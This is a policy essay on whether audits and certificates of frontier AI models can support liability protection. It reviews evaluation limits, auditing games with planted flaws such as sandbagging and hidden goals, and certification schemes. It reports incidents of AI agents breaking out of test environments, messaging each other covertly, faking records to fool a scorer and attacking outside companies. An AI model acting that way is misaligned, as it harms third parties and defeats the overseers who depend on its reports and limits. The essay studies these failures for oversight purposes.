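An evaluator who tests a model for three hours with a poor harness and finds nothing alarming has not ruled out danger. A law that treated this result as a pass would give developers a reason to hire the least thorough evaluator available. A certificate has to depend on evidence of safety, and an evaluator who cannot rule out danger does not have that evidence.

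OpenAI came closer to a finding of safety on its higher biological threshold, "Critical", which covers helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or completing the whole process without human help. Astra scored below the warning level on all four current tests, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. But the tests are indirect, because OpenAI uses predictions about proteins, viruses and evolution as substitutes for more dangerous design work. For three of the tests, OpenAI says a threshold is difficult to set, and it consulted a survey of 14 outside experts.

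An evaluator could certify that Astra scored below those thresholds. To certify that Astra cannot help an expert create a new pathogen, the evaluator would also have to show that the four tests represent the dangerous work well and that the thresholds are set at the right level. OpenAI does not claim to have shown this, and it kept the safeguards for High capability in place.

A certifier could avoid much of this uncertainty by assuming that every frontier model is dangerous and testing only its safeguards. That seems a better basis for a certificate, because it is clearer what safeguards are supposed to do. But the results still depend on the attacker. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts to hijack it through hostile instructions hidden in material it was reading. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 selected attacks of the same general kind and estimated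 that an attacker making 15 attempts per scenario would have an 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once, down from 27.0% for Sol.

Most of the gap comes from how the two tests were built. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, so Gray Swan's attacks were probably also harder than OpenAI's. A certificate that quoted only the 99.79% figure would be accurate but would mislead most readers.

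### When tests have caught a danger

Evaluations have a much better record when they are used to show that a danger is present. A single successful attack proves that a model can carry out that attack, however weak the rest of the test was. During OpenAI's tests, Astra escaped a web browser's protective barriers and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to gain full control. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached its Critical threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI had already decided that Astra might be Critical, tightened its security and paused work that did not comply, and the later evidence justified these precautions.

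Tests have also stopped a release. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is strong evidence for supporters of certification, because a developer gave up a valuable product launch over a test result. A certifier with the same tests could presumably have refused a certificate.

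AISI's simulated attacks are just as encouraging from this point of view. After noticing that models had attacked real open-source projects, the institute built a simulation of the same situation and found the behaviour in a new model without putting anyone at risk. AISI makes a similar argument about unexpected behaviour in its own cyber tests in July, saying that it exists to find such behaviour in controlled evaluations before more capable models are widely available.

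These successes show that evaluations can catch serious problems. But the tests had no deliberately planted flaws to count, so nobody knows what share of the dangers they missed.

Catching a problem also doesn't settle what to do about it. OpenAI published AISI's finding about Astra on the day it released the model, relying on additional safeguards and its own evidence that Astra behaved better than Sol. A few weeks later, it reportedly held back GPT-6.1 Astra over what sounds like a related problem. OpenAI may have had good reasons for treating the two models differently. But a certifier whose decision removed victims' rights would need to set its limits in advance and explain why 60 bad runs in 499 were or weren't acceptable.

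### Which claims an evaluator could sign today

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is cautious about testing before release. "Reliable pre-deployment safety testing has become harder to conduct," according to a passage in Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes the report's description of an "evaluation gap", in which benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. This leaves room for other evidence, such as monitoring after release. The report came out in February, and the disputes over Sol and Astra later in the year fit its description well.

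Careful evaluators already keep their claims narrow. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra improved substantially on the company's easy, medium and hard hacking challenges but solved none in the "Elite" tier. METR called an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a low-risk improvement only in relation to two dangers: automated AI research, and models that copy themselves and operate beyond human control. In AISI's test, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network in 2 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that the simulation had no active defenders.

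| Claim the evidence supports | Broader claim it does not support |
|---|---|
| Astra solved no Elite challenge in Irregular's tests | Astra cannot carry out the most difficult real attacks |
| GPT-5.5 completed a simulated network break-in in 2 of 10 attempts | GPT-5.5 would break into one in five defended networks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk improvement for two named dangers | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was safe |
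| Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol on replayed coding tasks | Astra will rarely misbehave for outside customers |
| Astra resisted 99.79% of OpenAI's automated hijacking attempts | Attackers will almost never hijack Astra |

Customers can use the claims on the left to compare two models, and developers can use them to find out whether a new safeguard works. A court could also weigh them as evidence, as California's new law allows, after hearing how the evaluators ran the tests and what they left out.

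A liability cap or immunity requires a certificate that supports something closer to the claims on the right. In the $20 billion attack, the victims would want to know whether the evaluators had tested the model against that kind of target, with tools as good as the attacker's and the same safeguards switched on. If they hadn't, even an accurate certificate would be no evidence of how the model would respond to that attack.

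## How often do auditors find flaws planted on purpose?

Researchers can measure how many flaws auditors miss by creating the flaws themselves. In an auditing game, one team trains a flaw into a model, and auditors who do not know what it is try to find it. With enough flawed models, researchers can estimate the detection rate from the share that the auditors catch. If they mix in sound models, they can also measure how often auditors report flaws that aren't there.

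Auditors' results so far range from complete success to worse than guessing:

| Game | Flawed and sound models | Auditors | Flaws caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal, March 2025 | 1 flawed | Four human teams | Three teams found it | Not measured |
| Deliberate underperformance, December 2025 | 2 flawed, 3 sound | One team, 160 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Same models, with training allowed | 2 flawed, 3 sound | Same team, 80 more hours | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
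| Open sabotage, January 2026 | 3 flawed, 2 sound | One person with an AI agent, two hours | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| AuditBench, 2026 | 56 flawed | AI agent, 16 attempts per model | 35.5% with chat alone, 58.0% with the best tool | Not measured |

None of these games comes close to establishing the roughly 94% detection rate that a $1 billion liability cap required in the earlier example.

### Games with human auditors

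In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers ran an auditing game in which three of four teams found a particular planted flaw, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. That 75% is the share of teams that found one flaw, but a certifier needs to know what share of different flaws one team would find, which the game did not measure.

Auditors did much worse when the game included sound models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from AISI, Anthropic and the research non-profit FAR.AI tested whether a team of three or four people could identify models that deliberately perform below their real ability. In the first round, the auditors could question the models and examine their internal workings but could not train them. They wrongly suspected every sound model, and the only model they were confident about releasing was flawed.

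When the researchers let the auditors train the models, the auditors caught the flawed model they had previously cleared. But they missed the other flawed model, which they had flagged before, and still suspected two of the three sound models. In both rounds, their false alarm rate was higher than their detection rate. If those rates held more widely, a model this team certified would be more likely to be flawed than one it didn't certify.

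Taylor and colleagues say their sample is too small to estimate a detection rate. Their later analysis, done when they knew the answers, suggested that the auditors could have caught both flawed models with more time, but that some false alarms would have been hard to avoid.

The most encouraging result comes from Anthropic's test of a lighter version of its pre-release audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data. They mixed these with two versions that weren't trained to sabotage, and gave all five to a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits. He correctly identified which were saboteurs and which were not.

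The researcher needed an AI agent that tested the models automatically, but the agent's reports and scores clearly exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. The agent had recorded plain examples of sabotage by the other two, but left them out when it summarised thousands of conversations. He found them by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

This shows that the audit can catch a model that doesn't try to hide what it is doing. It is weaker evidence of the detection rate, because an auditor who caught only 37% of such models would still catch three in a row about one time in twenty.

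Anthropic's auditors have also failed a harder test. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview describes the latest of four exercises in which the company planted flaws to check the audit methods it uses in practice. Its researchers chose a harmful behaviour that would be difficult to find, and the audit missed it. Anthropic considers the result consistent with its general warning that an audit may miss behaviour that rarely or never occurs during the audit or early internal use. The company was right to publish the failure, but a certifier cannot tell from one miss how often such misses happen.

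### Replacing the auditors with AI agents

Human auditors cannot repeat a game once they know the answer, and there are too few experts to run many games. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes using AI agents instead, since each copy can start without knowing the answer. A single agent found the hidden goal from the March 2025 game in 13% of attempts, and pooling the work of many agents raised this to 42%. Another agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious conversations that a person had to review. Anthropic warns that its researchers developed the first agent partly on the same game they used to test it, so the agent's results may not apply to other flaws.

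AuditBench covers many more flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's interests, in versions of one open model. They also trained each version not to reveal its planted behaviour. An AI agent investigated every version with 13 sets of tools. The most successful tool used a second AI model to write varied passages for the flawed model to continue.

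The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the flawed models. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group of models and 22.2% of audits of the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which training method best represents the difficulty of auditing future frontier models. A certifier therefore could not tell which success rate applied to its own audits.

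The scoring was also generous. The agent made ten guesses after each investigation, and the researchers counted a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. A certifier that treated every such guess as a finding would reject every model it examined.

Auditors can raise false alarms even when they are allowed to find nothing. In an experiment in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor was allowed to conclude that a model had no hidden quirk. But it rarely cleared a model with nothing planted in it when the instructions forbade that model from denying that it had a goal. Most often, the auditor was misled by a vague, harmless-sounding goal that would fit almost any model.

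### Does deeper access help?

Besides seeing a model's answers, a certifier's auditors could ask to examine the calculations inside the model or search its training data. Anthropic found that its agents needed both kinds of access to solve the March 2025 game.

AuditBench is less favourable to internal access. On one group of models, tools for examining or altering the model's internals raised the auditing agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models most strongly trained not to confess, the agent did nearly four percentage points worse with those tools than with chat alone. One tool meant to make models more honest led them to admit to faults they did not have. The agent wasted time on these false leads, and its overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

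A tool's value may also depend on the flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes an AI auditor looking for biases that researchers had planted in models for clinical tasks. All three internal tools helped it find racial bias, but one made it less likely to find age bias.

Checking a model's training data can reveal more than questioning the model when someone has deliberately added harmful examples to the data. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested whether auditors could detect a model's secret loyalty to a politician. Fixed sets of questions never exposed the loyalty unless the auditors knew which politician the model favoured, and even then they worked at most 17% of the time. Checking the training data did turn up planted examples. A flaw that arises by accident may leave no such examples.

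A legislature still has good reason to give certifiers deep access, since auditors can ignore a tool that doesn't help. But it shouldn't assume that this access will lead to a high detection rate. Sheshadri and colleagues saw agents overlook useful tools and misread accurate evidence, so certifiers have to test auditors and their tools together.

### Are planted flaws easier to find than real ones?

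Auditors in a game know that somebody has probably planted a flaw, and they keep looking until they find something. A certifier's staff might examine dozens of sound models and become less suspicious. Planted flaws may also be cruder than natural ones, because researchers usually add them with brief, specialised training that changes a small and recognisable part of the model. Sheshadri and colleagues think this may make them easier to find than a problem that develops more diffusely. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise says it is unclear whether a tool that helps auditors find planted behaviours will help them find natural ones.

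Anthropic's audits have missed a serious flaw that nobody had planted. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were doing hacking exercises that should have had no internet connection. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic says its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

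The auditors had seen milder forms of the same recklessness, but they had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted limits. When Anthropic later recreated this situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, so a handful of trials would probably have revealed the behaviour if anyone had thought to run them. An auditing game cannot fully measure how often auditors fail to think of the right test, because researchers can plant only the flaws they think of.

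The results of these games may also understate what a certifier could achieve. Most of the teams were small and had little time. The AuditBench agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and stopped after writing 25,000 tokens (roughly 19,000 words). A certifier could use a stronger agent and investigate for much longer. The researchers had also trained many of the flawed models to resist discovery, which an honest developer would not do.

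When auditors miss a planted flaw, it may be partly because the flaw is weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check on 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its documented flaw in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and much more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. A model that failed the check did not necessarily lack its flaw, since all 56 models in the main AuditBench experiments displayed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original model.

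It is unclear which errors are larger. Those that overstate auditors' ability are harder for a certifier to correct, because it can pay for more time and better agents but cannot obtain a list of unknown flaws.

The games also don't test whether auditors can find a missing safeguard, like the one exploited in the $20 billion attack, because researchers planted tendencies in the model itself. They could run a similar game by weakening one protection in a copy of a developer's system and asking auditors to find the weakness.

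### What a certifier would have to publish

A certification scheme could measure its detection rate by testing its own certifiers without warning. An independent body would take copies of a recent model, plant flaws in some of them and send them all to the certifier disguised as ordinary applications. The certifier's staff would use their normal tools, access and time. Disguising the trials would be hard, because a real application comes with company records and staff to interview. At a minimum, the people testing the model should not know whether it contains a planted flaw.

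The rule of three shows roughly how many trials this would take. To show with 95% confidence that its detection rate is at least 94%, a certifier would have to catch about 50 planted flaws without missing any. The exact numbers for the earlier example are:

| Legal effect | Detection rate needed | Flawed models if the certifier misses none | Flawed models if it misses one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption | 88.3% | 25 | 39 |
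| $1 billion cap | 93.9% | 48 | 76 |
| Immunity | 94.2% | 51 | 80 |

The certifier would also need about 60 sound models, with no false alarms, to show that its false alarm rate was below 5%.

Repeating an audit of the same model does not replace testing more models. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) is a good example of how to report repeated audits, although its medical models are much simpler than frontier models. An AI auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, but the three runs on each model always agreed, so the study counted them as 24 tests. By that count, the auditor caught 23 of 24 flaws, with a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. Even this excellent result would not establish the 88.3% needed for a presumption, because the interval extends below that figure.

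An average detection rate can also hide a kind of flaw that auditors usually miss. Using chat alone, the AuditBench agent identified an excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with users who were wrong in only 17 of 64. A certifier should therefore publish separate results for each kind of flaw, along with the access and time the auditors had, the false alarms and every failed trial. It could still keep the details of the planted flaws secret.

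The scheme would have to repeat the trials as models change. Treutlein and colleagues warn that a model might behave well whenever it recognises an audit, so a detection rate measured on one generation could overstate how often auditors would catch flaws in the next. Planting 50 flaws in every new frontier model would be expensive, but Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 flawed versions of a smaller model for one research project. Each new set could include flaws copied from recent incidents, such as Mythos 5's behaviour in the misconfigured exercise, to check whether auditors would catch them next time.

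## Should the certificate cover the model or the developer?

Planted-flaw trials can show how well a certifier judges models. A legislature could instead ask the certifier to judge the company that builds them, because a model's danger depends partly on how the company tests, guards and decides to release it. A 2023 proposal would certify whole countries rather than companies or models.

| Certificate | What the certifier inspects | What it can verify | What it misses |
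|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One version of a model, with its safeguards and tools | How that version behaved in stated tests | Other versions, stolen copies and harm before release |
| Developer | Testing, security, incident response and release decisions | Whether staff followed procedures in the cases the auditor examined | Flaws that good procedures fail to catch, and what the company hides |
| Jurisdiction | A country's AI rules and its regulator | Whether they meet an international minimum | A careless developer in a well-regulated country |

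*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) favours governance criteria because technical criteria go out of date as AI changes. Its example, ethics training for developers, is a weak test for a frontier model, since a certifier could confirm that every engineer attended and learn nothing about whether the model helps attackers. The paper also describes two common ways certification fails. A company may earn the certificate without changing what it does, or it may meet every requirement without achieving the certificate's purpose.

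### Why testing one model is not enough

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to focus on the company as a whole, because an auditor can be right about one model and still misjudge the danger from the company. They call this mistake an "abstraction error".

A frontier developer has many models, including research models, previews for partners and internal tools with more permissions than the public product. Tests of the best-known model provide little information about the rest. The developer can also make a certified model riskier without retraining it, by connecting a new tool or loosening a filter. And a model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat may still help with it when a program splits the request into many smaller tasks.

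Theft creates another gap. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies have had research stolen. If the attacker in the $20 billion example had run a stolen copy of the model, the developer's filters and monitoring would not have applied, even though the certificate would still have been accurate for the version on sale.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine computing hardware and governance too. A company that cannot account for its computing power may be training or running a model the auditor doesn't know about.

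### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the attack. OpenAI had run tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a program through one specified weakness. Perhaps 30% to 40% of these tasks are impossible, and many agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

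OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents found they could leave each other messages in a shared software repository. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the codes that would prove a successful break-in. But they believed the scoring system would also check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the codes. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never turned on the transcript check the agents were trying to fool.

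About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI says it did not intend for production, so OpenAI would have had no reason to seek a release certificate for it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, but with its filters for dangerous cyber requests switched off for the test. A certificate for Sol would have described the public version with its filters on, so it could have been accurate without making Hugging Face any safer. METR thinks those filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

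An auditor examining the company might have found warning signs. OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and that a model first gained administrator access to the shared repository on 26 June. With access to the monitoring records, the auditor could have asked whether anyone had noticed and what they did about it.

The Hugging Face breach was one of several such failures. Anthropic's models also reached other organisations' systems during hacking exercises, before any customer was involved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during limited internal use of another model, which the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and added monitoring before restoring limited use. In August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era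 of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as models become more capable.

These incidents are a good reason to inspect the whole company, but not to give it broader protection. If a developer certificate gave the company immunity for everything it did, that would include attacks by research models that no outsider had tested. Ball avoids this problem by keeping developers liable for their own use of a model.

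### What METR could and could not investigate

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some detail. The access was unusually deep, and METR published findings that were embarrassing for OpenAI.

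The investigation was much narrower than an audit of the company. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The questions didn't cover how well the safeguards worked, how far the attackers got, how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. A certifier would need to know most of this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

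METR also depended on OpenAI to choose and supply the data. It planned a two-day visit, and for the first two visits it had only about 285 transcripts. OpenAI then provided a much larger set, and METR significantly revised its report. An auditor who had stopped after the planned visit would have understood the incident less well and might not have realized it.

Most transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so METR used Sol to analyse them, although Sol had also taken part in the attack. The analysis contained errors, and in one case it made a malicious change to Hugging Face's code seem less deceptive than it was. METR noticed no lies but was not confident it would have detected any.

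The agents had also experimented with falsifying their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked command results. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler tampering. Like a financial auditor, an AI auditor has to consider whether the company falsified its records, but also whether the model did so without the company's knowledge.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says it noted every removal that was important to its conclusions. METR also admits that, while drafting and editing, it kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. A certifier with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about this.

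### How much can an auditor promise?

Brundage and colleagues use their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Typical engagement | What auditors can catch | What they can miss | Readiness (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks on one system, mostly testing it from outside | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, and basic safeguard failures | Gaps between documents and practice, and undisclosed models | Achievable now |
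| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal documents, interviews and some access to model internals | Negligence, and evaluation results picked to look good | Problems in areas they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment, and major undisclosed training runs | Deception through compromised monitoring or collusion | Possibly early 2027 |
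| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade detection | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels were based on the assumption that companies and funders would soon start investing heavily in the necessary tools. In January, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

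An auditor also draws different kinds of conclusions at the first two levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2. One sample conclusion for AAL-1 is that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. The sample for AAL-2 is that the auditor reproduced the company's capability evaluations and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. An auditor can be more confident of the AAL-2 conclusion, but a model could pass through the release procedure and still be dangerous.

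Cost is not the main obstacle to better audits. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. By comparison, the $1 billion cap in the earlier example saved the developer of a flawed model $760 million in expected liability.

Savings on that scale make AAL-2 hard to rely on, because its auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. A legislature that granted a liability cap on the basis of an AAL-2 audit would give companies a reason to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest higher levels when companies have strong incentives to cut corners, and liability protection would create such an incentive.

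### What the laws and bills ask auditors to check

California, Illinois and Congress have concentrated on developers' processes, but they ask auditors for different judgements.

The final text of SB 813 requires an IVO to show expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model and in choosing the metrics for that assessment. The law separately defines a "covered AI audit" as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. The state's criteria for IVOs concern AI "in operation", and it is unclear whether that includes a research model still under test.

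Illinois's SB 315 requires an annual audit of developers' compliance with the bill, starting in 2028. The bill covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), a law firm's summary of the bill as passed. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities, reduce risks, protect unreleased models and manage the risks of internal use. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with the law, describes any material deviations and examines the developer's internal controls.

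Much of this audit compares a company's conduct with rules the company wrote itself. A developer that set a weak safety threshold and followed it faithfully could get a clean report. This is the second kind of failure that Cihon and colleagues describe, in which a company follows the rules without achieving their purpose. The company's rules also affect how much the auditor sees. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to released models, and to internal models only where the risk comes from a model getting round oversight. The Hugging Face attack might qualify, since the agents tried to fake their own records, but a security failure without such an attempt might not.

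The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large developers to get a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain an IVO. The IVO would report at least every six months on whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and response to detected risks are adequate. The bill expressly includes risks from the company's internal use of its models.

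To be adequate, these measures must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. Whether the benefits outweigh this risk is the more useful question, but no current test can reliably estimate the chance of such a rare event. The IVO would have to combine a very uncertain probability with a judgement about economic and social benefits, on which AI security experts have no special authority.

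The IVO's lead assessor would sign a statement that the report is accurate, that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts, and that the assessment followed the regulations. The IVO would also give a signed opinion on whether the developer's corrective actions are adequate. A court should treat that opinion as a professional judgement about the developer, because the IVO need not have tested the weakness an attacker used.

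The two bills also define a reportable incident differently. Losing control of a model counts under the FRONTIER Act even if nobody is hurt, but under SB 315 only if it causes death or injury. A breach like the one at Hugging Face would therefore be reportable in Illinois only if it met another part of the definition, such as the part covering models that deceive their developers in ways that reveal a greater catastrophic risk. An auditor who relied on reported incidents could miss such a breach.

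### Certifying a country

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify countries for their oversight of AI. National regulators would apply the standards to companies. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export AI chips to them. The proposal is based on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for national aviation authorities.

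This arrangement lets a country join without revealing its companies' secrets to foreign inspectors, which matters most to the countries where frontier developers are based. A country whose regulator lacked the staff could ask the international organisation to monitor its companies directly. To be certified, each country might have to write the trade restrictions into its own law. Countries would then have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules, rather than agree each time to enforce them.

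The plan depends on enough agreement about minimum standards, and it leaves out military AI. Because it certifies countries, it also can't settle a lawsuit over a particular model. A country could have excellent laws and a competent regulator while one of its developers carelessly left out the safeguard that would have stopped the $20 billion attack. The country's certificate would not show whether that developer took reasonable care.

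A country's certificate could still help courts and regulators decide which countries' audits to trust. If an attack on a factory in France involved a model from the United States, a French regulator might give more weight to an American audit if the American auditing system met an agreed standard. A country's certificate could therefore support developer certificates, but it couldn't replace them.

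### Joining the evidence in a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. For a frontier model, a safety case can combine test results with evidence about the developer.

A developer might claim that its model will not materially help anyone wreck industrial equipment. It could support this with four other claims: evaluators brought out the model's full capability, its filters block requests for such help, the monitoring team would catch a persistent attacker, and nobody can steal the model. Tests of the model and its filters support the first two. The last two depend mostly on staff, security and procedures. An auditor could examine each claim separately and see which ones the conclusion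 depends on.

Setting out the argument this way also shows how doubts about the individual claims add up. If each of the four claims is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true could be as low as 80%. If even one is wrong, the developer's argument no longer supports its conclusion, although a disaster won't necessarily follow.

Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to verify most or all of a safety case at AAL-2 and every material part of it at AAL-3. They also want researchers to develop a safety and security case for the whole organisation. Such a case could cover training and internal tests, which a safety case for releasing one model would leave out.

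OpenAI applied a similar idea to training in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company saying it would keep its largest planned run on hold while it tested safeguards and gathered "more evidence of alignment". An outside body could judge such a decision better if OpenAI stated in advance, in a safety case, what evidence would be enough to continue.

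Still, a safety case can be wrong if its writers don't think to check one of its claims. A safety case for the ExploitGym tests would probably have stated that the agents could not communicate with each other. A reviewer who did not know how the shared repository worked might well have accepted that claim.

### Which certificate fits which kind of liability?

After a disaster, courts may have to answer different questions, depending on the victims' legal claim.

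| Question | Model certificate | Developer certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer take reasonable care? (negligence) | Useful if the certifier tested for the danger | Most useful, if the auditor examined the relevant decision |
| Was the product defective? (products liability) | Most useful, if it covers the version that caused the harm | Little use |
| Did the model cause the harm? (all claims) | Useful if tests showed what the model could do | Almost no use |

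A developer certificate fits negligence best because both concern the company's conduct. But an auditor who examined the company's general procedures may know nothing about the mistake in the lawsuit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that certified companies leave out an important safeguard in 2% of releases and other companies in 10%, and that a missing safeguard makes a disaster 100 times more likely. After a disaster, the chance that the safeguard was missing is about 92% for an uncertified company and 67% for a certified one. So although certified companies make this mistake a fifth as often, a certified company that has had a disaster still more likely than not made it.

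The victims' lawyers may also find out directly whether the safeguard was there. If it was missing, the company's good record elsewhere matters much less. The auditor's file could then be the best evidence for either side. It might show that engineers considered the safeguard and had a good reason to leave it out, or that they asked for it and a manager overruled them.

A claim about a defective product concerns the product itself. A bottling company can have excellent quality control and still sell a bottle that explodes, and under strict liability it is responsible despite its careful inspections. The European directive takes the same approach to software. American courts might give a developer's processes somewhat more weight in design-defect cases, where records of the alternatives the developer considered could help a court weigh the product's risks against its usefulness. A certificate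 stating that the developer held the required meetings would not help the court do this.

If a developer is strictly liable for all harm its model causes, victims do not have to prove a defect, and neither a model certificate nor a developer certificate excuses the developer. A certificate could still help the developer show that the model was not capable of what the victims say it did, but only if the tests could support such a broad negative claim.

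California's new law makes an audit relevant evidence without separating these questions. A developer could therefore present a process audit to a jury deciding whether its model was defective. The judge would need to explain that the audit provides little evidence on that point.

For harm before a model's release, a developer certificate is usually the better match. A claim by Hugging Face over the breach would most naturally be about whether OpenAI ran its tests carefully, since Hugging Face did not buy a defective product from OpenAI. An audit of how OpenAI isolated and monitored its agents would bear directly on that question, and it could help Hugging Face as easily as OpenAI.

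Supporters of developer certificates make a strong case that, despite these limits, good processes are the only thing outsiders can now verify with any confidence. An auditor can confirm that a company ran its evaluations, restricted access to the model and followed its release rules, but nobody can confirm that a frontier model will never help an attacker. Requiring such proof would leave certifiers with nothing to certify and remove a reason for companies to improve practices that reduce risk.

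That is a good argument for developer certificates, but they are still evidence only about the developer's processes. Even then, confidence in that evidence depends on which areas the auditor sampled and on the company's honesty. An auditor may concentrate on what is easy to document, such as committee minutes, and miss a repository through which 1,200 agents are exchanging messages.

A legislature that wanted to reward good processes could match the protection to what the auditor examined. A developer with a certificate for its release testing might get a presumption of reasonable care in a negligence case about that testing. The certificate would not help the developer if someone stole its model, or if the victims claimed that the product was defective.

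## When should a certificate lapse?

A certificate can become false after the certifier issues it, even if nobody lied and the tests were good. At least six kinds of change can cause this, and the developer controls only some of them.

| Change | Example | Who learns of it first |
|---|---|---|
| New version | The developer replaces the model behind the same product name | Developer |
| Further training | Extra training in coding weakens the model's refusals | Developer, or a customer who fine-tunes the model |
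| New tools | The model can now run commands on other computers | Developer or customer |
| Larger computing budget | A user lets the model work on one task ten times as long | User |
| New setting | A power company uses a model that the certifier tested as an office assistant | Customer |
| New attack | Someone finds a prompt that gets round the filters of an unchanged model | Whoever finds it, possibly a criminal |

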